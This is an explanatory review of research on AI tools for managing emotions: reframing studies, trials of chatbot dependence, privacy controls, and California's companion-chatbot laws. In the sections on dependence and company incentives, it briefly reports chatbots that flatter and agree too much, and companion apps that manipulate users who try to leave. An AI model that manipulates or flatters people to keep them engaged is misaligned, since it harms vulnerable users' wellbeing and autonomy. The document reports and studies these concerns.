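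The tool ran on GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models. Users flagged only 0.65% of its suggestions as inappropriate. In a few dozen of these, the model had repeated the user's self-criticism, as in "I may be a 'failure', but I'm still trying my best". Newer models probably make this mistake less often, but a reframing still has to refer to the painful thought without endorsing it.

### Reframings by people and by GPT-4

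In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people trained in reappraisal, or finding new ways to see a situation, in four studies with 3,740 participants. In the first study, both wrote reframings of short descriptions of upsetting situations. Independent raters, who were not in those situations, judged GPT-4's reframings to be better.

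The second study was more realistic because people described their own experiences in a live exchange and rated the reframings they received. GPT-4 again did better than the human writers. In the third study, the researchers paid the human writers extra for good work. The writers spent longer on the task, but GPT-4 still did better.

In the fourth study, labelling reframings as AI-written lowered their effectiveness ratings, but GPT-4 still scored higher. This result is the most relevant to people using a chatbot at home, because they know that AI wrote the words. It differs from Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's music experiment, in which people given correct labels showed no preference for AI.

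*Rethinking negative emotional scenarios*, a web page about the research, suggests some possible reasons. GPT-4's reframings scored higher for effectiveness, novelty and empathy. Its language was more complex, but complexity only weakly predicted quality. Reframings that stayed close to the situation did better regardless of who wrote them, which is consistent with the PhD student's edit.

Li and colleagues' results are good evidence that GPT-4 writes better reframings than trained strangers do. They are weaker evidence about friends and relatives, who know much more about the woman's life. The ratings also measured how effective a reframing seemed at the time, and the woman could stop believing a convincing one by the next morning.

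### When the words don't feel like one's own

People can find even a well-written reframing hard to accept. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each full account in the first person, reframing the negative thoughts. Negative emotion fell by 0.61 points on a five-point scale, while positive emotion barely changed. The study had no control group, so some of the fall may have come from writing about the experience or from the passage of time.

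The participants' sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93 points on a five-point scale. They were comparing it with something they had written entirely themselves, so the rating could hardly have risen, which makes the drop less concerning. In the authenticity ratings, participants felt that the new version was less like the person they were (down 1.29 points) but more like the person they wanted to be (up 0.61).

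Some found this encouraging. One said reading the text aloud sounded like "me affirming those things", and others said the first-person wording made the suggestions feel like part of them. The gap between the two selves bothered other participants, one of whom said the excessive positivity made "my dark side seem even darker". This reaction resembles the disappointment that Mauss and colleagues found in people who thought they ought to feel happier.

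Participants could also edit the AI's version. One objected to a sentence that committed them to embracing their identity, because they didn't feel certain enough to say that. Another corrected a passage that misrepresented what they meant. A third complained that the rewriting had smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". She had wanted a record of how tense the experience had been, but the AI had given it a happy ending. A sad song that matched her experience might have suited her better.

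The most important complaint came from a participant whose visa status kept him from visiting his family. The AI's reframing suggested that he could find ways to stay connected and supported, which he dismissed as "empty talk". His distress came from a real obstacle, not a thinking trap. Reframing suits thoughts that are more negative than the facts justify, so a good tool would first have to check whether the thought is true. If the woman's manager really does humiliate her every week, a tool that helps her see this more calmly may improve her evenings but also make it easier for her to stay in a bad job.

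### Four weeks after a single exercise

*A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression* (2026), the strongest trial with a later outcome, randomly assigned 7,505 American adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression to one of 12 ten-minute exercises or to a lesson about trout. In one exercise, people described a negative thought and a language model wrote a story about someone overcoming it. In another, called Interactive Cognitive Reappraisal, people learned why reframing is useful and then reframed their own negative thought. A third taught reframing through audio alone.

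The table compares the change in each group's scores with the change in the trout group's. The agency scale, which runs from 3 to 24, measures people's belief that they can find ways around their problems. The depression scale runs from 0 to 27.

| Exercise | Agency straight afterwards | Depression after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Story written by AI | +0.91 | −0.24 |
| Interactive Cognitive Reappraisal | +1.69 | −0.76 |
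| Audio guide to reframing | +1.18 | +0.05 |

All three exercises significantly increased agency at first. Four weeks later, the AI story had made no significant difference to depression. The benefit of Interactive Cognitive Reappraisal was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. Benjamin Kaveladze, who led the trial, wrote in ScienceAlert that this exercise and one other "meaningfully reduced depression" after a month. That claim is too confident given the corrected result, though he also describes the gains as small. Depression in the trout group fell by three points over the same period, about four times the extra reduction from the best exercise.

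The trial doesn't establish that people benefit more from reframing a thought themselves than from reading an AI's version. The researchers did not compare the two exercises directly, and a gap of half a point between groups of roughly 500 people could easily be due to chance. The interactive exercise had also been through nearly ten years of development. The audio guide also encouraged people to challenge their own thoughts, but it had no effect on depression after four weeks.

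The AI exercise also differed from Sharma and colleagues' tool because its users read a story about another person rather than choosing and editing a new version of their own thought. Participants did their exercise only once, whereas people who use a chatbot to manage their moods can return to it every evening. Still, the trial shows that a clear improvement straight after reading an AI-written story can largely disappear within a month. Sharma and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of their tool.

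### Pictures of a better outcome

A generated picture can also support reappraisal. Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2026), in *Visually grounded emotion regulation via diffusion models and user-driven reappraisal*, showed 20 healthy adults unpleasant and neutral photographs. Participants had 12 seconds to describe the photograph aloud in some rounds and to reinterpret it more positively in others, for example by saying that an injured person would recover. In half of the rounds, an image generator then turned their words and the original photograph into a new picture, which they saw for three seconds before rating how they felt.

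Reinterpretation alone improved ratings of the unpleasant photographs by 0.6 points on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with description. Adding the picture improved them by a further 0.8 points. Pictures based on plain descriptions made no significant difference, and Pinzuti and colleagues conclude that pictures help only in combination with reappraisal.

This doesn't quite follow, because people may have felt better simply from looking at something pleasant. A picture based on a plain description showed much the same unpleasant scene, while a picture based on a reinterpretation showed a nicer one. To rule this out, the researchers could have shown some participants a cheerful picture based on a stranger's reinterpretation. The photographs also showed other people's misfortunes, and it may be much harder to replace the image of one's own humiliating meeting.

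Users of this system still practise reappraisal, because they come up with the new interpretation themselves and the AI only illustrates it. They may not get this practice when a language model supplies the interpretation.

### Do people learn to reframe on their own?

The PhD student who chooses from three suggestions practises recognising a good reframing, but not coming up with one. Coming up with one is harder, and it is what the student needs to do during a meeting with a supervisor, when there is no time to consult a tool. Sharma and colleagues raise this objection themselves, warning against taking away the "productive struggle" and citing research on learning in which practice that feels harder produces more lasting skill.

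The main reply is that people also learn from good examples, and that someone who can't think of any other way to see a situation isn't practising much either. Several of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study said they got stuck on their own and that the suggestions gave them somewhere to start. After seeing a dozen reframings of their own thoughts, people might notice what the good ones have in common.

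Both arguments are plausible, and the field study provides little evidence for choosing between them. Two-thirds of users (67.4%) said they had learned how to deal with future negative thoughts, but they said so minutes after the exercise, before they had a chance to try. Neither adding definitions of the thinking traps and tips for overcoming them nor letting users ask for more suggestions significantly raised these ratings. People who began with strong emotions felt they had learned less than those who began calmer (3.14 compared with 3.57 out of 5). It may therefore be better to practise with the tool on mildly bad days than to use it for the first time in a crisis.

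A proper test has to measure how people do without the tool. *Moving Beyond Review* (2026) reports such a test for a related skill, reflective writing, with a language model that helped learners plan and draft their texts. The learners' gains while using the tool did not carry over reliably to a later test without it. This only partly supports the objection, because reflective writing is a different skill from calming oneself down, and failing to gain a skill is not the same as losing one. To show that a reframing tool weakens people's own ability, researchers would have to find that users became worse at reframing than similar people who never had the tool.

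Researchers could test how well people reframe upsetting thoughts without help, randomly give half of them an AI tool for two months, and then repeat the test without the tool. Sharma and colleagues also suggest asking whether users notice negative thoughts during the day and reframe them on the spot. A standard questionnaire on such skills already exists.

Developers could also design tools to teach reframing. Sharma and colleagues propose matching the difficulty to the user's skill. For example, a beginner might get three complete reframings, while a more experienced user would get only the name of the thinking trap, and an expert would get no help until they had written their own reframing. Another approach is to ask questions instead of supplying answers, as Socrates 2.0 does to lead users towards a new interpretation. In *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, Held,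 Pridgen and colleagues (2025) offered the tool to 61 adults for four weeks.

Tools that make users work harder may be less popular than ones that give a polished answer straight away. The easier tools may also be harder to give up, since Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that good experiences with AI support lead people to choose it again.

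## Dependence: a month of daily ChatGPT conversations and two weeks without AI

People tend to return to whatever quickly made them feel better, such as a friend, a run or a favourite album. This isn't harmful in itself, but the worry about AI is that some people come to need it and stop using their other ways of coping. Two large randomised experiments provide evidence on parts of this worry. In one, nearly 1,000 people talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. In the other, 625 regular users agreed to give up AI for either two weeks or a single day.

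### When a habit becomes dependence

If the woman whose manager criticised her starts telling a chatbot about her day every evening, she is a frequent user. If she opens it after dinner without deciding to, she also has a habit. She is emotionally dependent only if she relies on the chatbot for relief and finds it hard to cut back, or if it has displaced her other ways of coping. A few days without access to it would be a good test. If she is mildly annoyed and phones her sister instead, she isn't dependent, however many hours she had been spending on it.

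Time spent is therefore a poor measure of dependence. People who use a chatbot equally often may be enjoying themselves, looking for a little extra reassurance or relying on it to manage their emotions (*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*).

Addiction is a stronger claim. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* uses the word only for clinically significant symptoms, such as craving and tolerance (needing more to get the same effect). It uses "problematic use" for any use with bad consequences, such as falling grades.

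Some people describe experiences that sound like addiction. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on an analysis of online posts by people who could not stop thinking about a chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit. One had chest pain when not chatting. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, sorted posts from two Reddit forums by theme. The largest group, about 39%, concerned problems with self-regulation, including dependence and relapse. But one of the forums was r/ChatbotAddiction, so many of its users had already decided that they had a problem. The posts therefore can't be used to estimate how common such experiences are.

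*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept, because there is too little evidence that users' lives suffer. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, likewise concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

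Most of the research is too weak to settle the matter. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) reviewed 22 empirical studies of reliance on conversational AI and related problems, and rated 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Yan selected and rated the studies alone, so another reviewer might have rated some differently.

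The questionnaires are also a problem. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers have adapted many of them from scales for smartphone or social media addiction, and some may fail to distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. A programmer who panics when ChatGPT goes down an hour before a deadline could get a high score without ever having talked to it about their feelings.

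Distress at losing a chatbot is better evidence of emotional reliance, but it can also be ordinary grief, like the grief people feel when a friend moves away, which we don't usually call dependence. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after major updates to ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app. After an update removed erotic roleplay from Replika, the share of negative posts on its forum rose from 13% to 38%. On the ChatGPT forum, the share rose from 20% to 33% after the release of a reportedly colder model. Some users said their chatbot was "gone". Julian De Freitas, who led the study, told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient.

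OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The number who are dependent could be lower, because attached users may cope well without the chatbot, or higher, because people can rely on it without writing anything affectionate.

### Five minutes a day for 28 days

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral, professional version, or speak to a more emotionally expressive one. They also randomly assigned participants to choose their own topics or to get a new prompt every day, which was either personal (such as reflecting on what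 they were most grateful for) or impersonal (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

Participants rated their loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and their emotional dependence and problematic use on scales from 1 to 5. The questions about dependence covered how much participants felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they felt without it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

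By the end of the trial, people were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because everyone used it. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

The trial can compare different ways of using ChatGPT. The table shows how each was related to people's scores at the end, after accounting for their earlier scores. The numbers are regression coefficients, and a minus sign means a lower score.

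| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

Participants were randomly assigned a voice and topic, but not an amount of time to talk, so the last row shows only a correlation. Lonelier people may have talked for longer. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but it doesn't account for events during the month. For example, someone whose partner left in the second week would probably talk to ChatGPT more and also end the month lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect.

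The differences between the randomly assigned groups are small, and the results for voice are harder to interpret than they look. People typed for an average of 4.4 minutes a day but talked to the expressive voice for 6.2. Fang and colleagues adjusted for this, in effect comparing people who had used ChatGPT for equally long. But if an expressive voice makes people talk for longer, and this makes them more dependent, the adjustment removes part of the harm from the results. Suppose the last row means that each extra minute a day causes dependence to rise by 0.10. The expressive voice's extra 1.8 minutes would then raise it by 0.18, more than the 0.11 by which the voice seems to lower it after the adjustment.

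The result for personal topics does not have this weakness, because people with personal prompts talked for less time than those who chose their own topics. Without the adjustment, their dependence would probably look even lower. The lower dependence is surprising, since we might expect people to become more dependent on a chatbot when they tell it about their lives. Perhaps a new prompt every day kept them from going over the same trouble repeatedly, or made the conversations feel like homework.

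Heavy use was also more strongly linked to dependence among people assigned impersonal topics than among those who chose their own. Fang and colleagues suggest that some of these people may have relied on ChatGPT for help with decisions and problems rather than for comfort. If so, the dependence scores mix practical and emotional dependence.

People who trusted the chatbot more, saw it as a friend or believed that it shared their emotions tended to be more dependent on it at the end, as did people who had used companion chatbots before. These links came from exploratory analyses and don't show what causes what. Depending on a chatbot could also lead someone to see it as a friend.

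Few participants seem to have been seriously dependent. The average dependence score was 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. The researchers hadn't measured dependence before then, so they would have missed any increase in the first few days. Average use stayed at around five minutes a day all month. Most people did roughly what the researchers had asked, with no sign of the escalation we would expect from an addictive product. But even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so we can learn little from the trial about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

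### Whom people would rather talk to

At the start and end of the trial, the researchers also asked participants whether they would rather confide in a human or an AI about personal matters. Shi and colleagues report that among people assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. The changes were negligible among people with impersonal topics.

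Shi and colleagues don't make clear whether these are percentages or percentage points. A starting figure of 70 would fall to about 63 in the first case and about 60 in the second. They also don't report a direct test of the differences between the groups. Still, the study assigned topics at random and had over 300 people in each group, so it is reasonable to conclude that a month of talking to an AI about personal matters makes people more willing to do so again.

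That doesn't mean they had become dependent, since the group whose preferences shifted most had lower dependence scores than the group that chose its own topics. People can prefer confiding in an AI and still be able to manage without it. After 28 conversations about their lives, these participants knew what confiding in an AI was like, and some were probably pleasantly surprised. They may also have favoured AI in their answers because the researchers had spent a month asking them to confide in one.

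The answers are also only stated preferences, and nobody recorded whom participants turned to after their next bad day. Someone who says she would rather talk to an AI about a problem with her manager may still tell her sister, because her sister calls and asks.

### Two weeks without AI

Taking AI away from users is a better way to test whether it displaces other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 306 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and another 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked whether people had sent messages from their ChatGPT accounts on any device. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had complied.

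Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to make an average person less lonely than about 54% of the group. Zhao and colleagues had predicted effects on both loneliness and emotional state but did not correct for testing two predictions. The loneliness result (p = 0.028) would have narrowly missed significance with a standard correction. However, two weeks after the experiment the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, which was significant even after a correction.

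People who gave up AI for two weeks also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. In daily surveys, they reported more social interactions than the one-day group. The evidence that they spent more time socialising is weaker. The paper's summary describes a significant increase, but the average difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.077), although the difference grew significantly over the two weeks. Time spent working did not change.

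In their own accounts, 42% of the two-week group described better social interactions, 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones. About 8% said they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as recipes or ideas for work, and such questions can easily lead to longer conversations.

These benefits could also have other causes. Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for one day or two weeks, and those who expected two weeks without it to make them more sociable may have made more effort. In the one-day group, 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, perhaps because the researchers paid $80 for completing the two weeks and less than $6 for the one day. Zhao and colleagues got similar results with a method that adjusts for uneven drop-out, but no adjustment can fully account for people who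 left for unknown reasons.

The experiment is better evidence about AI displacing contact with other people than about using it to manage moods. Of the participants, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Yet participants seem to have turned to each other more when they lost access to AI, so an AI tool can take up time people used to spend with friends even if it doesn't act like a friend.

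Giving up AI made no significant difference to people's emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing. This is mildly reassuring about dependence, because if many ordinary users needed ChatGPT to cope, two weeks without it should have made them feel worse. But a small minority could have struggled without noticeably changing the average. The experiment was also unlikely to include the most dependent users, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week.

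The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. That could happen without emotional attachment. For example, someone who stopped asking coworkers for advice two years ago may have lost more contact with other people than a heavy user who signed up last month.

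### Companionship on Character.AI

People use Character.AI, where chatbots play characters, much more emotionally. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the United States. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, and those with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use them this way. Companionship from a chatbot did not appear to make up for having few people to rely on. But more intensive use in general was linked to higher wellbeing, possibly because the intensity questionnaire partly measured enthusiasm, such as pride in using chatbots, and cheerful people may be more enthusiastic about their hobbies.

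Zhang and colleagues say that the link between companionship and lower wellbeing was stronger among intensive users. The gap widened because users with other motives had higher wellbeing the more intensively they used the platform, with a rise of 0.30 for each step up in intensity. For those who mainly wanted companionship, the rise was 0.31 smaller, so their wellbeing hardly changed with intensity.

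What people told the chatbot may matter more. Among companionship users, those who disclosed more had lower wellbeing, by about 0.30 for each step up in disclosure. Conversations with a lot of disclosure were often about emotional distress, and 18% of them included suicidal thoughts, so these people may have disclosed more because they were already struggling. The patterns for intensity and disclosure appeared only when the researchers classified people by their stated main motive, not by how they described their relationship with the chatbot.

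A single survey can't show which came first, so for *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) contacted 1,182 users again about a year later, and 439 replied. People who had used the chatbots intensively at first later used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. People who had wanted companionship at first later used them more intensively. We would expect this pattern if use reinforces itself, but a lasting trait such as shyness could also produce it.

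At the second survey, people who were still heavily involved with the chatbots had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement: the chatbots take up time that people would otherwise spend with others, which lowers their wellbeing. But they measured all three at the same time, so the causation could run the other way. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to a chatbot to fill empty evenings.

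People's initial involvement had no significant direct link to their wellbeing a year later, and the indirect links, through later use, were tiny (−0.02 to −0.03). Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, so heavy involvement is not inevitable. But nearly two-thirds of the original group did not reply, and they may have been more likely to quit, or more absorbed in the platform, than those who replied.

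The 2025 survey, the follow-up and the MIT trial all found that people who are more involved with chatbots are worse off in some way. The deactivation experiment provides some evidence that AI causes part of this. The influence may well run in both directions. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, a meta-analysis of 21 papers linked chatbot use to later loneliness and loneliness to later chatbot use.

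### How relief could weaken coping

Dependence would be most worrying if using the tool gradually created the need for it. Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a review of earlier research, that AI support can relieve distress now while leaving people less able to regulate their emotions later.

As an example with invented numbers, the woman's distress after a bad day might be 8 out of 10. If she goes for a run or phones a friend, it falls to 5 by bedtime. A chatbot gets it down to 4 in ten minutes, so she starts using the chatbot instead. Six months later she is unfit, her friend has stopped expecting her calls, and she has had little practice at calming herself down. Her distress still falls to 4 with the chatbot, but only to 7 without it.

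The chatbot is no better than before, but its advantage has grown from one point to three because she now copes worse without it. If asked how much it helps, she would probably say more than ever, and she would be right. Her ratings after each conversation would stay as good as in the first week. To detect the loss, someone would have to measure how she copes on an evening without the chatbot.

There is reasonable evidence for the first step, quick relief. People often feel better straight after using these tools, even if much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Shi and colleagues report a shift in preferences that supports the next step, from relief to repeated use, as does the continuity in use among Character.AI users. However, people in the MIT trial did not talk to ChatGPT for longer as the month went on, and many users of other mood apps lose interest within weeks.

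The deactivation experiment is the best evidence on whether AI use displaces contact with other people, since it changed people's use of AI and measured the effect on their social lives. The effect was small and came mainly from people who used AI for practical tasks. Emotional use could have a larger effect, because a bad day is one of the main reasons to phone a friend, or a smaller one, because people often use a chatbot in the middle of the night, when they would otherwise lie awake.

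The claim that less practice weakens people's ability to cope is the most important step in the argument, and it has the least support. The objection that AI-written reframings deprive people of practice raises the same issue, and the evidence is thin there too. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI gradually lost expertise, but judging a scan is very different from calming down after an argument. In the deactivation experiment, people who had gone two weeks without AI felt more competent and autonomous than the other group two weeks after the break ended. They may have regained some confidence by managing on their own, but the questions were about feeling capable in general, and there had been no significant difference when the break ended.

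The loop can also run the other way. A chatbot might calm the woman enough to phone her friend, or help her work out what to say to her manager, so she has fewer bad evenings to manage. Some SoulNote users became more open with family and colleagues. Denton and colleagues also mention that practising a difficult conversation with an AI can make people more confident in the real one, and that companions may benefit people who already have a moderate social network. For these people, the tool adds to other ways of coping, whereas in the harmful loop it replaces them.

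Researchers could test for the harmful loop in much the same way as they would test for a loss of reframing skill. They would give a random half of a group an AI tool for several months and then take it away, but this time they would measure how long people take to recover from a bad day without AI.

### Songs do not answer back

None of these experiments involved generated songs, which lack much of what might make people dependent on a chatbot. Unlike a song, a chatbot asks how the meeting went and may remember the manager's name the next day, without needing anything in return. In the MIT trial, dependence was higher among people who saw ChatGPT as a friend or thought it shared their feelings. It is harder to believe either about a song, although one NoRe student did feel that "someone was empathizing" with her.

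Denton and colleagues also worry that people who get used to an AI that always agrees with them may find the disagreements and demands of real relationships harder to tolerate. This concern hardly applies to music. People have listened to recorded music, which can't disagree with them, for over a century, and a song about her day gives the woman little reason to expect her sister to always agree with her.

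A finished song is also more secure than a chatbot's personality. Replika users lost their chatbots' personalities overnight and had no way to save them. If she downloads her songs, an update to the generator can't change them, though it could stop her from making new ones in the style she likes.

Songs do share chatbots' quick relief and constant availability. They probably also displace time with other people, since participants in the deactivation experiment saw more of others even though few had been using AI for company. The woman loses almost nothing if she used to spend that time listening to other music, but if she used to spend it telling her sister about her day, the song removes the reason for the call. But she can also send her sister the song, which is easier than sharing a long chatbot exchange and might even start a better conversation.

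Tools such as SoulNote, in which people develop songs in conversation with an AI, are more like chatbots, and the risk of dependence on them may come more from the conversation than from the music. Researchers could test this by taking away only the chatbot for two weeks and asking people what they miss. Participants would keep their finished songs and could request new ones through a simple form.

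## Who steers the mood: company incentives, personal data and legal protection

The company that runs a mood tool partly determines whether the woman whose manager criticised her comes to depend on the tool. The company decides what happens after a sad song ends, how long it keeps her diary entries and whether it uses them for anything else. She can feel better after a song and still know little about these decisions.

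### What a company gains from a bad evening

Suppose she can choose between two song apps. The first helps her work out what is bothering her, so she opens it only twice a month. The second cheers her up a little but doesn't address the problem, so she opens it 16 times a month. The numbers are invented, but a company that counted return visits would rate the second app eight times as highly. If the company tested many small changes and kept those that brought people back more often, it could end up with the second app without anyone wanting her to stay unhappy.

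People may also return to a tool because it helps them. A company's incentive to encourage use depends on how it earns money. Advertising brings in more when people stay longer, whereas a company that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for the computing behind every extra song, so it profits most from customers who make few songs but never cancel. Many mood apps are instead used too little, as Music eScape was when its users typically made two playlists.

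Shi and colleagues argue that chatbot companies have strong incentives to maximise time spent, messages and return visits, and that this leads to chatbots that flatter and agree too much. They also cite research on companion apps that use manipulative tactics when people try to leave. This evidence is about chatbots, and a song can't plead with a listener to stay.

However, music companies do sell changes in mood. De Aguiar (2024), in *Music and Affectivity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, lists Spotify, YouTube, Endel and Brain.fm among the services that promise music that produces specific feelings. *Making personalization ✨delightful✨* argues that Spotify presents its personalisation as almost magical to encourage listeners to enjoy having their data used. Neither work shows that a music service keeps people sad for profit. To find out, researchers would need the company's records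 of which changes to its service it tested and how it chose between them.

### Why diary entries and mood logs are sensitive

A playlist reveals something about a listener's mood, but a diary entry usually also gives the reason. The woman's two sentences about her slides describe a conflict at work, her low opinion of herself, and her manager, who never agreed to be described in an app. A few months of dated entries could show that she sleeps badly before meetings or is thinking of resigning, which she might not want her employer or an insurer to know. If she turns an entry into a song with lyrics, anyone who hears the song may learn the same things.

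*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which what people write to chatbots can expose them. Language models can infer personal attributes from seemingly harmless text with up to 85% accuracy, even when the writer has tried to hide them. Companies may also use conversations to train their models, which can memorise parts of the text and later reproduce them. American health privacy law doesn't cover most chatbot companies, though many users believe it protects what they tell a chatbot. Kwesi and colleagues think people underestimate these risks because the harm is less tangible than that of financial fraud, for example.

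Research tools can have the same weakness as commercial ones. NoRe, for instance, sent diary text to one outside company and a description based on that text to another.

### Which privacy controls people want

Kwesi and colleagues studied how privacy controls affect people's willingness to confide in a chatbot. They identified nine common controls across 87 chatbot apps, then recruited 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant imagined using a new chatbot for anxiety, low mood or a relationship problem. For each of four controls, participants rated how it would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel and how helpful they would expect the chatbot to be.

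The table shows odds ratios comparing some of the controls with the option to delete a conversation. A ratio below 1 means people tended to rate the control lower than deletion.

| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling protected | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat without saving it | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Switch memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Extra identity check at login | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
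| Opt out of model training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Process data only on the device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The 0.71, 0.81, 0.93 and 1.05 were not significantly different from deletion. Everything else in the table was.

Strangely, people gave the lowest willingness ratings to on-device processing and opting out of training, the two controls that stop a company from receiving or using their words in the first place. Many did not understand these controls. One participant thought on-device processing meant being able to continue the conversation on another device. The training opt-out also alerted people to a use of their data that they hadn't thought about, and some doubted that opting out would work.

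Kwesi and colleagues write that these controls "significantly reduced" willingness, but they compared the controls with deletion, not with having no control. An opt-out could have an odds ratio of 0.31 and still make people more willing to use a chatbot, if deletion made them much more willing. The study is therefore not a reason for a company to remove its opt-out.

Deletion was popular partly because people wanted to choose what stayed on record. Some worried about what a partner or other loved one might find, and others didn't want to be reminded of their worst evenings. One participant, rating unsaved chats, called a record of such evenings a "cringe archive". NoRe's calendar of past songs keeps a similar record, although five SoulNote users found it helpful to return to theirs. The extra identity check appealed to people who worried about a "snoopy spouse" or relatives who knew their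 phone password.

About a third of participants (32.8%) said that controls, especially deletion, would let them be more honest. A similar share (34.2%) doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 40 people said both. More honesty might make the chatbot more useful, but it also gives the company more sensitive data, so a delete button that doesn't fully delete could leave people worse off than having no button. Participants were answering about imagined chatbots, and someone who is upset while using a real one may not look at the settings.

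### What SB 243 requires

California was among the first places to regulate chatbots that people use for company. Its law SB 243, set out in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think it was human. They must have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. They must also warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

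SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition excludes simple voice assistants, bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and some video game characters.

SB 243's definition depends on what a system can do, so a company can't avoid the law just by calling its product an assistant. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether it is covered, unless an exclusion applies. While SB 243 was still a bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that it could cover a business's chatbot if the chatbot offered ongoing dialogue or emotional support. On this reading, the law probably covers ChatGPT.

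It probably doesn't cover a song generator like Suno. The user types in ordinary language but gets back a recording, and the generator doesn't build a relationship with her. NoRe would probably be exempt for the same reason, even though it receives far more intimate text than many chatbots. MindScape and Resonance are harder to classify because they write a new question or suggestion from what they know about the user but don't hold a conversation. SoulNote would have the weakest case for an exemption if a company offered it in California, because it asks about the user's day, responds to the answers and asks how the song felt.

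SB 243 covers systems that can meet social needs, "including by" having human-like features and sustaining a relationship. That could mean a system must do both to be covered, or that these are only examples. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think a system must be able to recall past interactions to be covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243, unlike New York's law, doesn't mention keeping a user's history. It is therefore unclear whether SB 243 covers a journaling app that chats warmly every evening but retains nothing from earlier conversations.

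### Adam's Law

In September 2026, California passed a stricter law for children, SB 1119. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Business groups had opposed an earlier version unless the legislature amended it (CalChamber, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026), but OpenAI supported the final law (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

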